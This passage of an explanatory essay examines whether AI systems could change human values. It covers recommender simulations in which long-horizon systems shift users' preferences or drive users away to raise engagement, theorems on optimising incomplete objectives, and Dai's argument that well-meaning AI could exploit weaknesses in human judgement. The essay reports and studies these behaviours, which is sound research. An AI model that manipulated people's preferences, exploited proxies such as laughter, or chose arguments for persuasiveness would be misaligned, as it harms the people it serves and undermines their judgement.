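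Lengthening the planning horizon can create an incentive to influence someone and then remove it. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step and eventually going negative. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and leaving the person alone earns 5. Influence is ahead from six steps (10 to 6) through fifteen, then falls behind at sixteen (15 to 16). A system that plans 10 steps ahead would therefore influence this person, while one that plans 5 or 20 steps ahead would not. Without knowing how the rewards develop, a designer couldn't tell which horizons are safe.

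A short planning horizon also does not help a person who has already changed. A system that plans only one step ahead leaves Bob alone if he is sceptical, but if he already believes conspiracy theories, it keeps showing them to him because he likes them now.

It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma where an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set their learning algorithms to count only the current round, so the agents should have defected every time.

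Ordinary versions of the algorithms almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a learner side by side and periodically overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimised only for the current round's reward. But learners that often happened to cooperate did better over time, so the procedure copied them. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, though nobody had changed the rewards or told any learner to look ahead.

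Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates how much each action is worth, sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating in about 80 to 90% of rounds. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated it was mostly collecting the point for having cooperated before. As a result, the agent overestimated the value of cooperating.

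### Two simulated audiences

Cooperating with oneself is harmless, but the same foresight could lead a feed to change its users. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation of a news site. At each step, a user of some type arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always makes that type of user more interested in it. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict what the user will click.

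The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, each using 20 recommenders, and compared them with matched trials without it. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, and they improved sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The researchers had built some drift into the rules, so the evidence is the difference between the two sets of trials. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those with population-based training caused more drift above 60% accuracy and less below it.

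After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. A recommender can produce such an audience without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the users who don't respond to what it shows. A survey of the remaining users would still show a large change in average taste. Studies of real feeds would have to follow the same people over time to tell whether users' tastes had changed or users with other tastes had left.

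In their 2022 experiments, Carroll and colleagues simulated individual users of a recommender system. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and items that point closer to that direction are more engaging. Every user's preference starts near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80 degrees, and less randomly still around 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with those preferences. Users shift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to the ones they already have. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

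They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over a longer horizon. They scored the items users picked by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items. A third recommender also had a long horizon, but its training gave equal weight to all three scores. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

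| Whose preferences set the score | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but it moved users' preferences far from where they had started and into one region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, the items users now chose had no value to them. A company that measured only engagement would have considered this recommender its best product. The recommender trained on all three scores got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon one but kept users' preferences much closer to their initial ones.

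The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. Users given a random feed tended to drift the opposite way. Limiting the recommender to looking one step ahead therefore reduced the change in this simulation but did not prevent it.

Nobody told the long-horizon recommender that some users were more predictable or where on the circle to find them. It found the strategy from the rewards alone, so an ordinary learning method can discover it. But the researchers made the strategy easy to find. They gave the recommender only six kinds of list to choose from, and they say they designed the experiment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They can't guarantee that real people's preferences change by the rule they used. They expect beliefs about the world to play a part too, whereas their simulated users had beliefs only about what the feed would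 offer next. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much a real feed would change anyone.

### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

A sceptic can accept all of Bob's arithmetic and still doubt that any real system will behave this way. The model assumes full knowledge of everyone's preferences and how they change. The system in Bob's example has only two actions, and the first one it tries might well work. A real system has to learn that a particular series of posts or remarks changes people, and then that the change helps it meet its objective weeks later, after many other things have also happened to them.

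Krueger and colleagues allow for this objection by distinguishing three conditions. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the system actually does it. A news feed has an incentive to drive away users who are harder to predict. The incentive stays hidden if the learning method doesn't take into account who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the feed may not pursue it, because working out which articles put people off is too hard or because making better predictions improves performance more.

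Bob's example shows only that an incentive can be present. The systems in the two simulations acted on such an incentive, but in small worlds that made this easy. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence of this kind happens in practice. In their 2024 paper, they still considered it an open question whether today's recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Experiments with language models can test real systems more directly.

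The objection is a good reason not to infer behaviour from a formula, but it is less reassuring about the future. In the prisoner's dilemma test, a developer could have watched an agent behave as intended, then added a routine tuning procedure and got an agent that behaved differently, without changing the objective. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. That mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site. The 60% threshold also suggests that a weak system may leave people alone because it can't yet find a way to benefit from changing them. A developer who tested only an early, less accurate version of that recommender would have found no extra drift, and might have concluded that population-based training was safe for users.

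## Could humour disappear because no objective mentions it?

The long-horizon recommender in the simulations changed its users because doing so increased engagement. Humour could also disappear as a side effect, as it might when the family's assistant fills the half hour after dinner with podcasts and phone calls. The worry is that a powerful system would treat everything its objective omits the same way, and that nobody can write an objective that covers everything.

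### A future that lacks only boredom

Yudkowsky made this case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail. His best-known example is boredom, or the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except this one, finding a single excellent experience and replaying it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that cares about feeling it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but not about whether it has.

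Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An efficient optimiser would explore for a while, settle on the best option it had found and stick with it. People keep wanting novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of how evolution built them.

Humour may be an even odder accident. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, one participant guessed that evolved aliens would very likely have something like pleasure and pain, might well have boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. The same participant thought an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would probably lack both boredom and humour. In reply, others asked for the arguments behind these guesses, and what a sense of humour had to do with whether a civilisation was interesting.

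Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be. His post gives little of the argument, which he says rests on about three-quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The post is also about what an AI would build, whereas the family already has a sense of humour. Applying the argument to them requires explaining how a system that ignores humour would reduce it.

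### Ten hours of work and play

Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between work, w, and play, p, and their well-being is √w + √p. Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either adds less than the one before, so an even split is best. Five hours of each gives a well-being of 4.47. A system whose objective counts only work will assign all ten hours to work, and well-being will fall to 3.16. Play disappears even though the objective doesn't penalize it, because every hour of play could be used for work.

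The last column of the table uses a different formula for well-being, which multiplies the hours of work and play before taking the square root.

| Hours of work | Hours of play | √w + √p | √(w × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.79 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 10.00 |

If the person starts with two hours of work and eight of play, the system first raises their well-being from 4.24 to 4.47 and then lowers it. Anyone who evaluated the system at the halfway point would have approved of it. The same pattern also occurs in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which optimising a stand-in measure more strongly first improved performance on the real measure and then reduced it.

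Now suppose that better technology gives the person twenty hours instead of ten. Under the same objective, the person works all twenty, and their well-being returns to 4.47 even though they never play. A researcher who tracked only total well-being would conclude that nothing had been lost, but an even split of the twenty hours would have given 6.32.

This counts as a recovery only if work can make up for missing play. In the last column it can't, so well-being stays at zero however many hours the person works. Yudkowsky sees boredom in roughly this way, since he thinks the endless repetition makes all the other values in that future worthless. Humour looks more like the first formula. Most people would probably say that a life with friends, music and interesting work but no jokes is poorer but not worthless. Still, some friendships consist largely of jokes, and the second formula may fit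 those better.

### What the theorem proves

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of the first result. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective covers only J of them (J < L). The person always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any attribute uses up some limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum level below which it cannot fall. The system keeps changing the world in small steps until its objective is as high as it can go.

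If this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. Suppose it settled with play still above its floor. The system could then score higher by reducing play a little and using the freed resource for work, so the process would not have settled.

A second theorem identifies when the person ends up worse off, since an attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster. Its main condition is *compactness*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can follow from diminishing returns, where trades between attributes are worthwhile at first but eventually stop being so. Under this condition, every fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push the person's well-being to or below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted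 attribute has a low enough floor.

In one example, a recommender's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. As the recommender optimises, total value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls below where it started, whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

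The condition about floors matters a great deal. Nobody can play for less than zero hours, so in the illustration the person's well-being never drops below 3.16. If they had started with one hour of work, one hour of play and eight wasted hours, their well-being would have been 2, and the work-only system would have improved it. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this objection with a similar example about happiness and beauty. He adds that compactness excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising an incomplete measure can do harm in those cases too. He concludes that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

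Neth's criticisms concern the second theorem. The first, by which omitted attributes end at their minimum, doesn't need compactness and is more relevant to humour. It would allow a family to be better off overall and never laugh. But as Neth points out, it describes only where the process ends, not how long that takes.

### Adding humour to the list

Including humour in the objective may not be enough to preserve it, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They model researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then release it to optimise the world with ever-increasing power. They call the agent's values catastrophic if, whatever optimisation method it uses, the outcome in the limit is as bad as possible by human standards. They also define partial catastrophes, in which human value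 ends at or below some chosen level.

In one version, the test guarantees that the agent cares about everything people care about, though it may weigh those things differently. In the work-and-play illustration, such an agent might give one point for each hour of work and 0.9 for each hour of play. It would always prefer more play if that didn't reduce work. But an hour of work scores slightly more, so the agent assigns all ten hours to work, as the agent that ignored play did.

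Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is general when the possibilities are bounded. If no attribute of an outcome can be increased without reducing another, some agent of this kind would steer towards that outcome. This holds even for whichever of these outcomes people like least. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A total catastrophe requires a set of possibilities that they describe as not very natural.

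Another version of the test limits how often the agent may disagree with people. Suppose two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. The agent rates three of the settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest rating to the fourth, in which the trains collide. It will choose that setting, even though it is wrong about only one in four. If people regard no state of the world as perfect, one such mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many states there are. When the states form a continuum, some catastrophic agent can pass even an extremely strict test, because its disagreement with people can be confined to a tiny region around the worst state.

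These results are proofs with small worked examples, and Cross and colleagues did not simulate any training. Their conclusion is also weaker in one respect than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2021 theorem, which shows that, under its conditions, *every* objective with an omission eventually does harm. Cross and colleagues show that *some* objective which passes the test would do harm, and they acknowledge that the one they construct for the continuum is not particularly natural. Yudkowsky claimed that the future would very probably be dull if the inheritance of human values failed. Cross and colleagues extend his concern to agents whose objectives leave nothing out, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce such an agent.

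They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as a *quantiliser*, which picks from the better options rather than always choosing the best one. If a work-only system chose at random from the top tenth of possible splits, the person would get half an hour of play on average.

### What jokes depend on

Nothing in these models is specific to humour. Psychologists have proposed several compatible purposes for it. Laughing together seems to bring people closer, as a successful tease does. A quick joke is also hard-to-fake evidence of a quick mind, which some evolutionary psychologists think helped people attract partners. Humour also helps people deal with broken rules. On one account, people laugh when something violates a norm or an expectation but seems harmless. A daughter can complain about her father's driving by joking about it, and he can laugh instead of having to defend himself.

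If humour is only a means to such ends, one could argue that losing it wouldn't matter as long as the ends survived. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued similarly about human values in general, using the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a formula of some 8,000 parts. If somebody deleted the formula, engineers who knew the aim was to win at chess could build another that worked as well. Another participant replied that if Deep Blue had enjoyed those 8,000 parts, losing them would have been a horrible disaster for it, whether or not it still won. People enjoy jokes for their own sake, and a more efficient way to bond wouldn't replace that enjoyment.

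The theorem assumes that more of any attribute uses up something scarce, but humour often doesn't. People can joke while loading the dishwasher without slowing down, so an optimiser would gain nothing by stopping them. But jokes also need certain conditions, some of which compete with common objectives. Those conditions could become rarer without anyone deliberately taking humour away, as the aliens do in "Jokester".

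Idle time is the clearest case. A warehouse scheduling system might stagger everyone's breaks so that the packing line never stops. Each worker would get as much rest as before, but they would no longer have idle time together.

Many family jokes also began as something going wrong. If the navigation system never takes a wrong turn, the family never spends a night at the wrong campsite and has no story to tell about it. Almost any useful objective penalises mishaps, so optimisation works against them more directly than it does against idle time. Nobody would design a worse navigation system to preserve them, and it would be strange to ask for one.

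Tolerance of offence might disappear more slowly. Suppose a company installs a tool that rewrites messages between colleagues to minimise complaints. The tool softens sarcasm because some people take it badly. After a few years, sarcastic remarks in person may sting more than they used to, so people make fewer of them. This change would be a by-product if the tool's objective counts only complaints about written messages. If it also counts complaints about remarks made in person, the tool has an influence incentive as well.

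There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would eliminate humour. Soldiers and prisoners are known for their jokes, though they have less comfort and often less freedom than workers under a scheduling system. People who rarely experience serious mishaps may find smaller ones funny. The warehouse workers would probably joke about the schedule. The illustration also assumes that somebody wants to fill every free hour with work, but an AI that took over much of the workers' work could give them more idle time. It therefore seems more plausible that people would joke less, or about different things, than that humour would disappear. Researchers could test the weaker claim by measuring how people joke with present systems.

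### Competition without a plan

All the arguments so far involve a system that optimises something. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers how valued traits could disappear through competition alone. He challenges the belief that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. In his dystopian scenarios, evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the kinds of being that people care about.

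Play and display would be vulnerable in such a world if their benefits no longer outweighed the time and effort they take. Suppose that being funny has survived partly because it demonstrates intelligence. If employers and prospective partners could easily test intelligence directly, people who still spent their evenings perfecting anecdotes would be at a disadvantage to rivals who used the time for something else, and anecdotes could become less common even if nobody disliked them.

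Even a small disadvantage adds up. In another invented example, suppose that half of all companies tolerate joking at work and their number grows by 2% a year, while the number that forbid it grows by 3%. After about 470 years, only 1% of companies would tolerate joking, though there would be about 11,000 times as many of them as at the start. Joking becomes rare in this example but doesn't disappear. It would disappear only if the companies competed for something limited, such as customers or land, so that the growth of some forced others to close.

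The example also assumes that jokes slow a company down. If laughing together helps people cooperate, companies where people joke might grow faster, and competition would preserve humour. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, or whether the answer would stay the same once AI systems did most of the cooperating.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a system could relentlessly optimise one imprecise objective only if it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Otherwise, many systems would compete and the world would be less uniform. This is a fair objection to the fragility argument, which depends on a dominant optimiser. But in Bostrom's scenarios, nobody is powerful enough to stop the competition, so humour would still be under threat without a dominant AI. Complaining would also do less good under competition, because a company that brought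 jokes back on its own would fall further behind.

### Would the system know better, or would people object?

The fragility argument is easiest to make about a system that has only the values somebody wrote down. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that no written list could be complete. Someone buying a product, for example, may consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and much else without being able to say exactly how much each one counts. But he argues that language models don't need the list, because they absorb human values from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. He also thinks no physically possible computer could fully work out a realistic utility function, which would rule out the unlimited optimiser of the theorems.

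Human writing is full of jokes, so a language model has presumably learned that families enjoy teasing each other. This makes an AI much less likely to be as ignorant of humour as the agents in the models are. But the AI might not act on what it knows. The family's assistant might explain what teasing does for people and still fill the half hour after dinner, because its training rewarded quiet evenings.

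A human helper with the same instruction would probably behave differently. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares objectives for AI to contracts between people, which also leave much unsaid. People fill the gaps by considering what their community would think wrong, and the paper argues AI systems need to learn to do the same. A nanny told to keep the evenings peaceful would know not to forbid the children to joke. But she might well put on a podcast. No community has a rule against that, so even a system that respected every unwritten rule could use up the family's idle time.

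The family could also notice and tell the assistant to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting people revise the objective at regular intervals. People can keep improving their situation if they always choose the attributes they currently care about most, and if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If the system destroys things for tiny gains, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

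In the work-and-play illustration, people would have good reason to object. Someone who works all ten hours could raise their well-being from 3.16 to 3.79 by taking back thirty minutes for play. That would recover nearly half of the well-being they had lost, because extra play adds the most when they have none.

This reasoning assumes that they still want it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the person's utility function fixed. Suppose instead that well-being is √w + a√p, where a is the strength of the person's taste for play, and that a starts at 1 and shrinks when they don't play. If a reaches 0, ten hours of work still gives 3.16, but that is now the most any split can give. Like Alice, the person would be sincerely satisfied and have no reason to revise the objective.

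Complaints therefore protect humour better if people act before they stop caring. The daughter was fifteen when the assistant arrived and would probably miss the teasing for years, but her brother was six and might grow up thinking that families normally listen to podcasts at dinner.

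## Could an AI that is trying to help still corrupt human values?

The family's assistant caused trouble because it was trying to raise a crude score. Suppose the manufacturer replaces that assistant with one that is trying to do what the family wants. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano called this property *intent alignment*. Like the earring in Alexander's story, the new assistant has no aim of its own that conflicts with the family's.

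In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai argued that an AI that is trying to help could still damage the values of the people it serves. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and on inputs chosen to fool them. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses, which an AI could trigger by accident. He has no formal definition of such a failure, but his rough idea is that people's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less random answers outside it.

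### How a classifier fails

Amodei and colleagues include *distributional shift* among their five research problems. It occurs when a system receives inputs that differ from the ones it learned from. A program that learned to recognise cows from photographs of farms may miss a cow on a beach, because nearly all the cows in those photographs were standing on grass.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has chosen because the system gets it wrong, and it can look almost identical to one the system gets right. Suppose a program measures the brightness of each of a photograph's 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a fixed weight of +0.01 or −0.01 for that pixel, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "dog". A photograph of a dog scores 0.5. Someone then changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. The total falls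 by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.5, and the program no longer labels the picture a dog, although a person would hardly notice the difference. If each pixel had instead been made brighter or darker at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01.

So a system can be very reliable against accidents and still be easy to fool for anyone who searches for its mistakes. Modern systems are far more complicated than this one, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats every system of its time as vulnerable to such attacks, and says that even superintelligent systems may never become robust. Dai suspects that human judgement similarly copes with daily life but might not cope with something that searches hard for what a person will approve of.

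### Strange situations and strong temptations

Dai describes four ways an AI could cause this kind of damage, including by giving people so much power, or putting them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gives an example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If people could live as software, they could easily copy themselves. Someone who believes every person should have an equal vote would then have to accept that one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Shah says this seems bad but probably follows from our current values, because people haven't thought it through. An AI that learned about fairness from ordinary elections and applied it faithfully would give every copy a vote.

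Dai offered a harder case in the discussion of a companion post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. A player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. Dai asked whether the player may shut the game down, and whether it matters if they save it first but never plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same computer. Leaving the game on isn't automatically the safe choice, because if shutting it down would be fine, the computer could be used for something more valuable.

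One commenter answered with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea that it is wrong to permanently destroy unique knowledge and experience. By that principle, the player could shut the game down after saving it, as long as someone might resume it one day. In reply, Dai imagined two computers connected only by a button. A creature in one can press the button to blow up the other, along with the creature inside it, and collect a small reward. It never had access to the other creature's knowledge, so it deprives itself of nothing, and the principle seems to permit the killing. The commenter said the principle was meant to make sense in a range of realistic cases, not in every imaginable one, which is close to what Dai was claiming about human values in general.

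Researchers could test part of this claim by asking people the same questions several weeks apart. If their answers about the game changed much more than their answers about a stolen bicycle, their judgement would be less stable in unfamiliar cases. The test wouldn't show which answers were wrong, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare them with.

An AI could also offer options that are irresistible to some of a person's motives. Dai gives the example of more powerful versions of today's addictive games and social media. Suppose the son, now nine, asks for a game that never gets boring. The assistant writes one overnight and adjusts it whenever his attention drops. The assistant has given him what he asked for, but he keeps playing and misses a friend's birthday party he had looked forward to all week.

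Shah takes this further in the Alignment Newsletter, where he summarises research by others. He imagines a paradise in which everyone is always on recreational drugs that have no side effects, and thinks it unlikely that people there would check whether they had wanted this. The danger of temptation is familiar and doesn't depend on any comparison with machine learning. It is also fairly easy to measure, because researchers can ask people beforehand how long they want to play and then count the hours. We can still only guess how much more tempting than present games an AI could make one.

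### Tuning jokes to one man's laughter

A less familiar danger could arise when an AI tries to find what people like most. If people misjudge how good some things are, the search may select the thing they overrate most instead of the best one.

Suppose the father asks the assistant for jokes he will find funny. It can't observe what he finds funny, but it can hear him laugh. People also laugh because they are nervous or tired, or because somebody else is laughing. The assistant might discover that late at night a certain squeak followed by a long pause makes him laugh until he cries, though he says the next morning that it wasn't funny.

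An example with invented numbers shows how searching harder could make this worse. Suppose a joke's funniness is the rating the father would give it after thinking it over, and these ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. His laughter matches the funniness, except that one joke in 10,000 contains something like the squeak, which adds 10 to his laughter. The assistant can't try a million jokes on him, but it has learned to predict his laughter, and it picks the joke with the highest predicted laughter.

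| Jokes searched | Chance that at least one has the squeak | Average laughter at the chosen joke | Average funniness of the chosen joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 12.5 | 2.5 |

When the assistant chooses from a thousand jokes instead of a hundred, the father hears funnier ones. With ten thousand, the assistant usually picks a joke with the squeak, and the average funniness of its picks drops by almost half. Among a million jokes, about a hundred have the squeak, and the assistant can choose the funniest of those. The father then laughs nearly five times as hard as he did at the best of a hundred jokes, but the joke is no funnier. The funniest joke in the million would have scored about 4.9. A company that tested the assistant on a hundred jokes would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

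This argument depends on the squeak being rare and very powerful. If many small things each added a little to the father's laughter, more searching would usually still find him funnier jokes. Researchers could test this by recording how much listeners laugh, then asking them to rate the jokes in writing a day later. If laughter and ratings diverged as the search grew larger, that would support Dai. But a system could also learn to raise the next-day ratings, so they wouldn't be safe to use as its new objective.

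So far the assistant has only bypassed the father's sense of humour. It would change it if he took his laughter as a sign that the squeak was funny, began making the squeak himself at dinner, and came to find ordinary jokes slow. Whether people's taste follows their laughter in this way is a separate question.

*The first great joke told by AI might be the last one* (2025), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, begins with Kierkegaard's story of a clown who warns a theatre audience about a fire and gets applause. Yampolskiy notes that by May 2025 AI systems could explain jokes but hadn't matched the best human comedians, and he suggests that a great original joke may be the missing fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. The introduction adds that if people fail to align AI, "we might all die laughing". This is speculation, and partly a joke. Nobody has shown that a joke could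 be fatal, but Dai's argument only requires one that makes a man laugh at something he doesn't find funny.

### Arguments that work whether or not they are right

Dai's remaining worry is that an AI could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because somebody sincerely asked for its help. The daughter, at eighteen, asks the assistant whether she has a duty to give away her savings. Suppose any one argument has an 80% chance of persuading her if it supports the right answer and a 20% chance if it supports the wrong one. If she hears a single argument and it persuades her, the odds that its conclusion is right quadruple.

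Now suppose the assistant has reached its own conclusion in good faith, drafts ten arguments for it and shows her the one most likely to persuade her. If each argument succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten arguments for the wrong answer would persuade her is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For the right answer it is almost 100%. Her being persuaded now raises the odds that the conclusion is right by a factor of only about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. The assistant never lied to her, and a human adviser who picks the best of ten arguments does much the same thing.

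Dai suggests that many ineffective charities may already exploit weaknesses in the part of the mind that judges how much good an action does. He also mentions cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as possible cases of people exploiting such weaknesses in each other. Experiments can measure how often an AI persuades people, but they can't show that it persuaded them of something false unless the truth is known, which is rare for moral questions.

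### Can people catch their own mistakes?

One commenter on the post thought the analogy with machines was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, so they should be able to notice when an input is suspicious. The commenter expected quick moral intuitions to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but wasn't sure that careful reasoning would. Machines get adversarial examples wrong even when the examples closely resemble their training data, whereas human reasoning has coped with a world very different from the one people evolved in.

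Dai agreed that people have a safety mechanism, because intuition and reasoning can check each other and people feel confused when the two disagree. A commenter on the companion post, cousin_it, had given the example of someone whose grand theory implies they should kill a whole class of people, but who feels in their gut that this is wrong. But intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. And a person who feels confused may not know what the safe choice is. Dai thinks these checks often protect people from one another but would probably fail under heavier optimisation.

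Researchers can partly test this by giving an AI more attempts at writing a misleading argument and seeing whether people get worse at spotting the flaw. Dai and his critic are both extrapolating when they discuss systems far more capable than any that exist.

Another commenter, who worked on intent alignment, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly but asked what else the analogy added. To this commenter, the available solutions seemed quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning. Dai replied that the analogy had changed his estimate of how common the failures are. He used to think people had something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now thought people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs, and often behave badly outside it.

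This part of his case depends most on analogy. We can't infer how often people fail from how often image classifiers do, and the two differ in at least one important way. Developers usually stop training a classifier, while people keep learning. This should help people adapt if the world changes slowly enough, but it also makes the effects of a bad input last longer, because a person who falls for a bad argument may carry its conclusion into the next decision, whereas mislabeling a photograph doesn't change a fixed classifier.

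A third critic asked how someone's values could be mistaken when those values are the standard for judging mistakes. The critic expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai said he had no definitive answer, but suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of the world, which can break down if a situation is strange enough. He also thought that a value learned in childhood in familiar situations seemed less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and that random answers to alien questions were more like the cosmic ray case.

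Another critic posed the objection as a dilemma. If people can never identify the errors in their values, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, their values as a whole were never mistaken. But people may identify an error too late to prevent the harm, like a gambler who understands his addiction only a year after losing his house.

### Would a well-meaning AI see the problem coming?

The critic who doubted that values could be mistaken also argued that if Dai could think of this problem, a much more intelligent AI could too. The critic added that if a user believed corrupting people's values was wrong, an aligned AI would share that belief and try hard to avoid it.

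Dai replied that other people may care less about the problem than he does, and that their AI systems might be no more careful than they are. He also wasn't sure that his own AI could protect him. It might face many choices that it couldn't settle by itself, and it might not know how to ask him about them without the risk of corrupting his values.

The family's new assistant could easily end up in this position. Suppose it is deciding whether to stop playing podcasts after dinner. It could ask the father, "Do you miss teasing the children?" or "Are you enjoying the quieter evenings?" If it knows him well enough to predict that he would say yes to either, its choice of question determines the answer. A more neutral question would still make him think about teasing, perhaps for the first time in a year. If the assistant asks nothing, the podcasts continue and his taste for teasing keeps fading.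 Dai thought that an AI that was too cautious might be unable to decide, or might make many poor choices because they seemed safe, while one that wasn't cautious enough might corrupt him despite its best efforts.

His critic saw this as a lack of knowledge, which an AI could handle by weighing the benefit of learning more against the drawbacks of waiting. That works if the father already has a view for the assistant to discover. If he forms one only when somebody asks, studying him longer won't reveal it. Researchers can measure how serious this problem is by randomly splitting a group in half and wording the same question differently for each half. If the wording made little difference even when an AI chose it for each person, Dai's dilemma would be much less worrying.

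The other problem in Dai's title is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else. As Shah summarises it in the Alignment Newsletter, an attacker can check whether the victim has started to act on the attacker's values, but a defender has trouble telling manipulation from useful information. A helpful assistant has the same trouble when judging its own remarks. Shah agreed that both problems were real and neglected, and disagreed with Dai mainly about how to solve them.

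## Do today's AI systems change what people want and believe?

Dai and his critics were discussing systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can observe people using today's systems. Social media feeds provide the most direct evidence, because their algorithms already choose posts for millions of people who never asked to have their politics changed.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

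During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a large group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But after about three months, the researchers detected no change in the users' political attitudes or in how polarised they were.

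Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, considered this paper and three others by the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, and concluded that changing a feed's algorithm can reduce polarisation only to a limited extent. This is a narrower conclusion than that the algorithm has no effect on anyone's politics.

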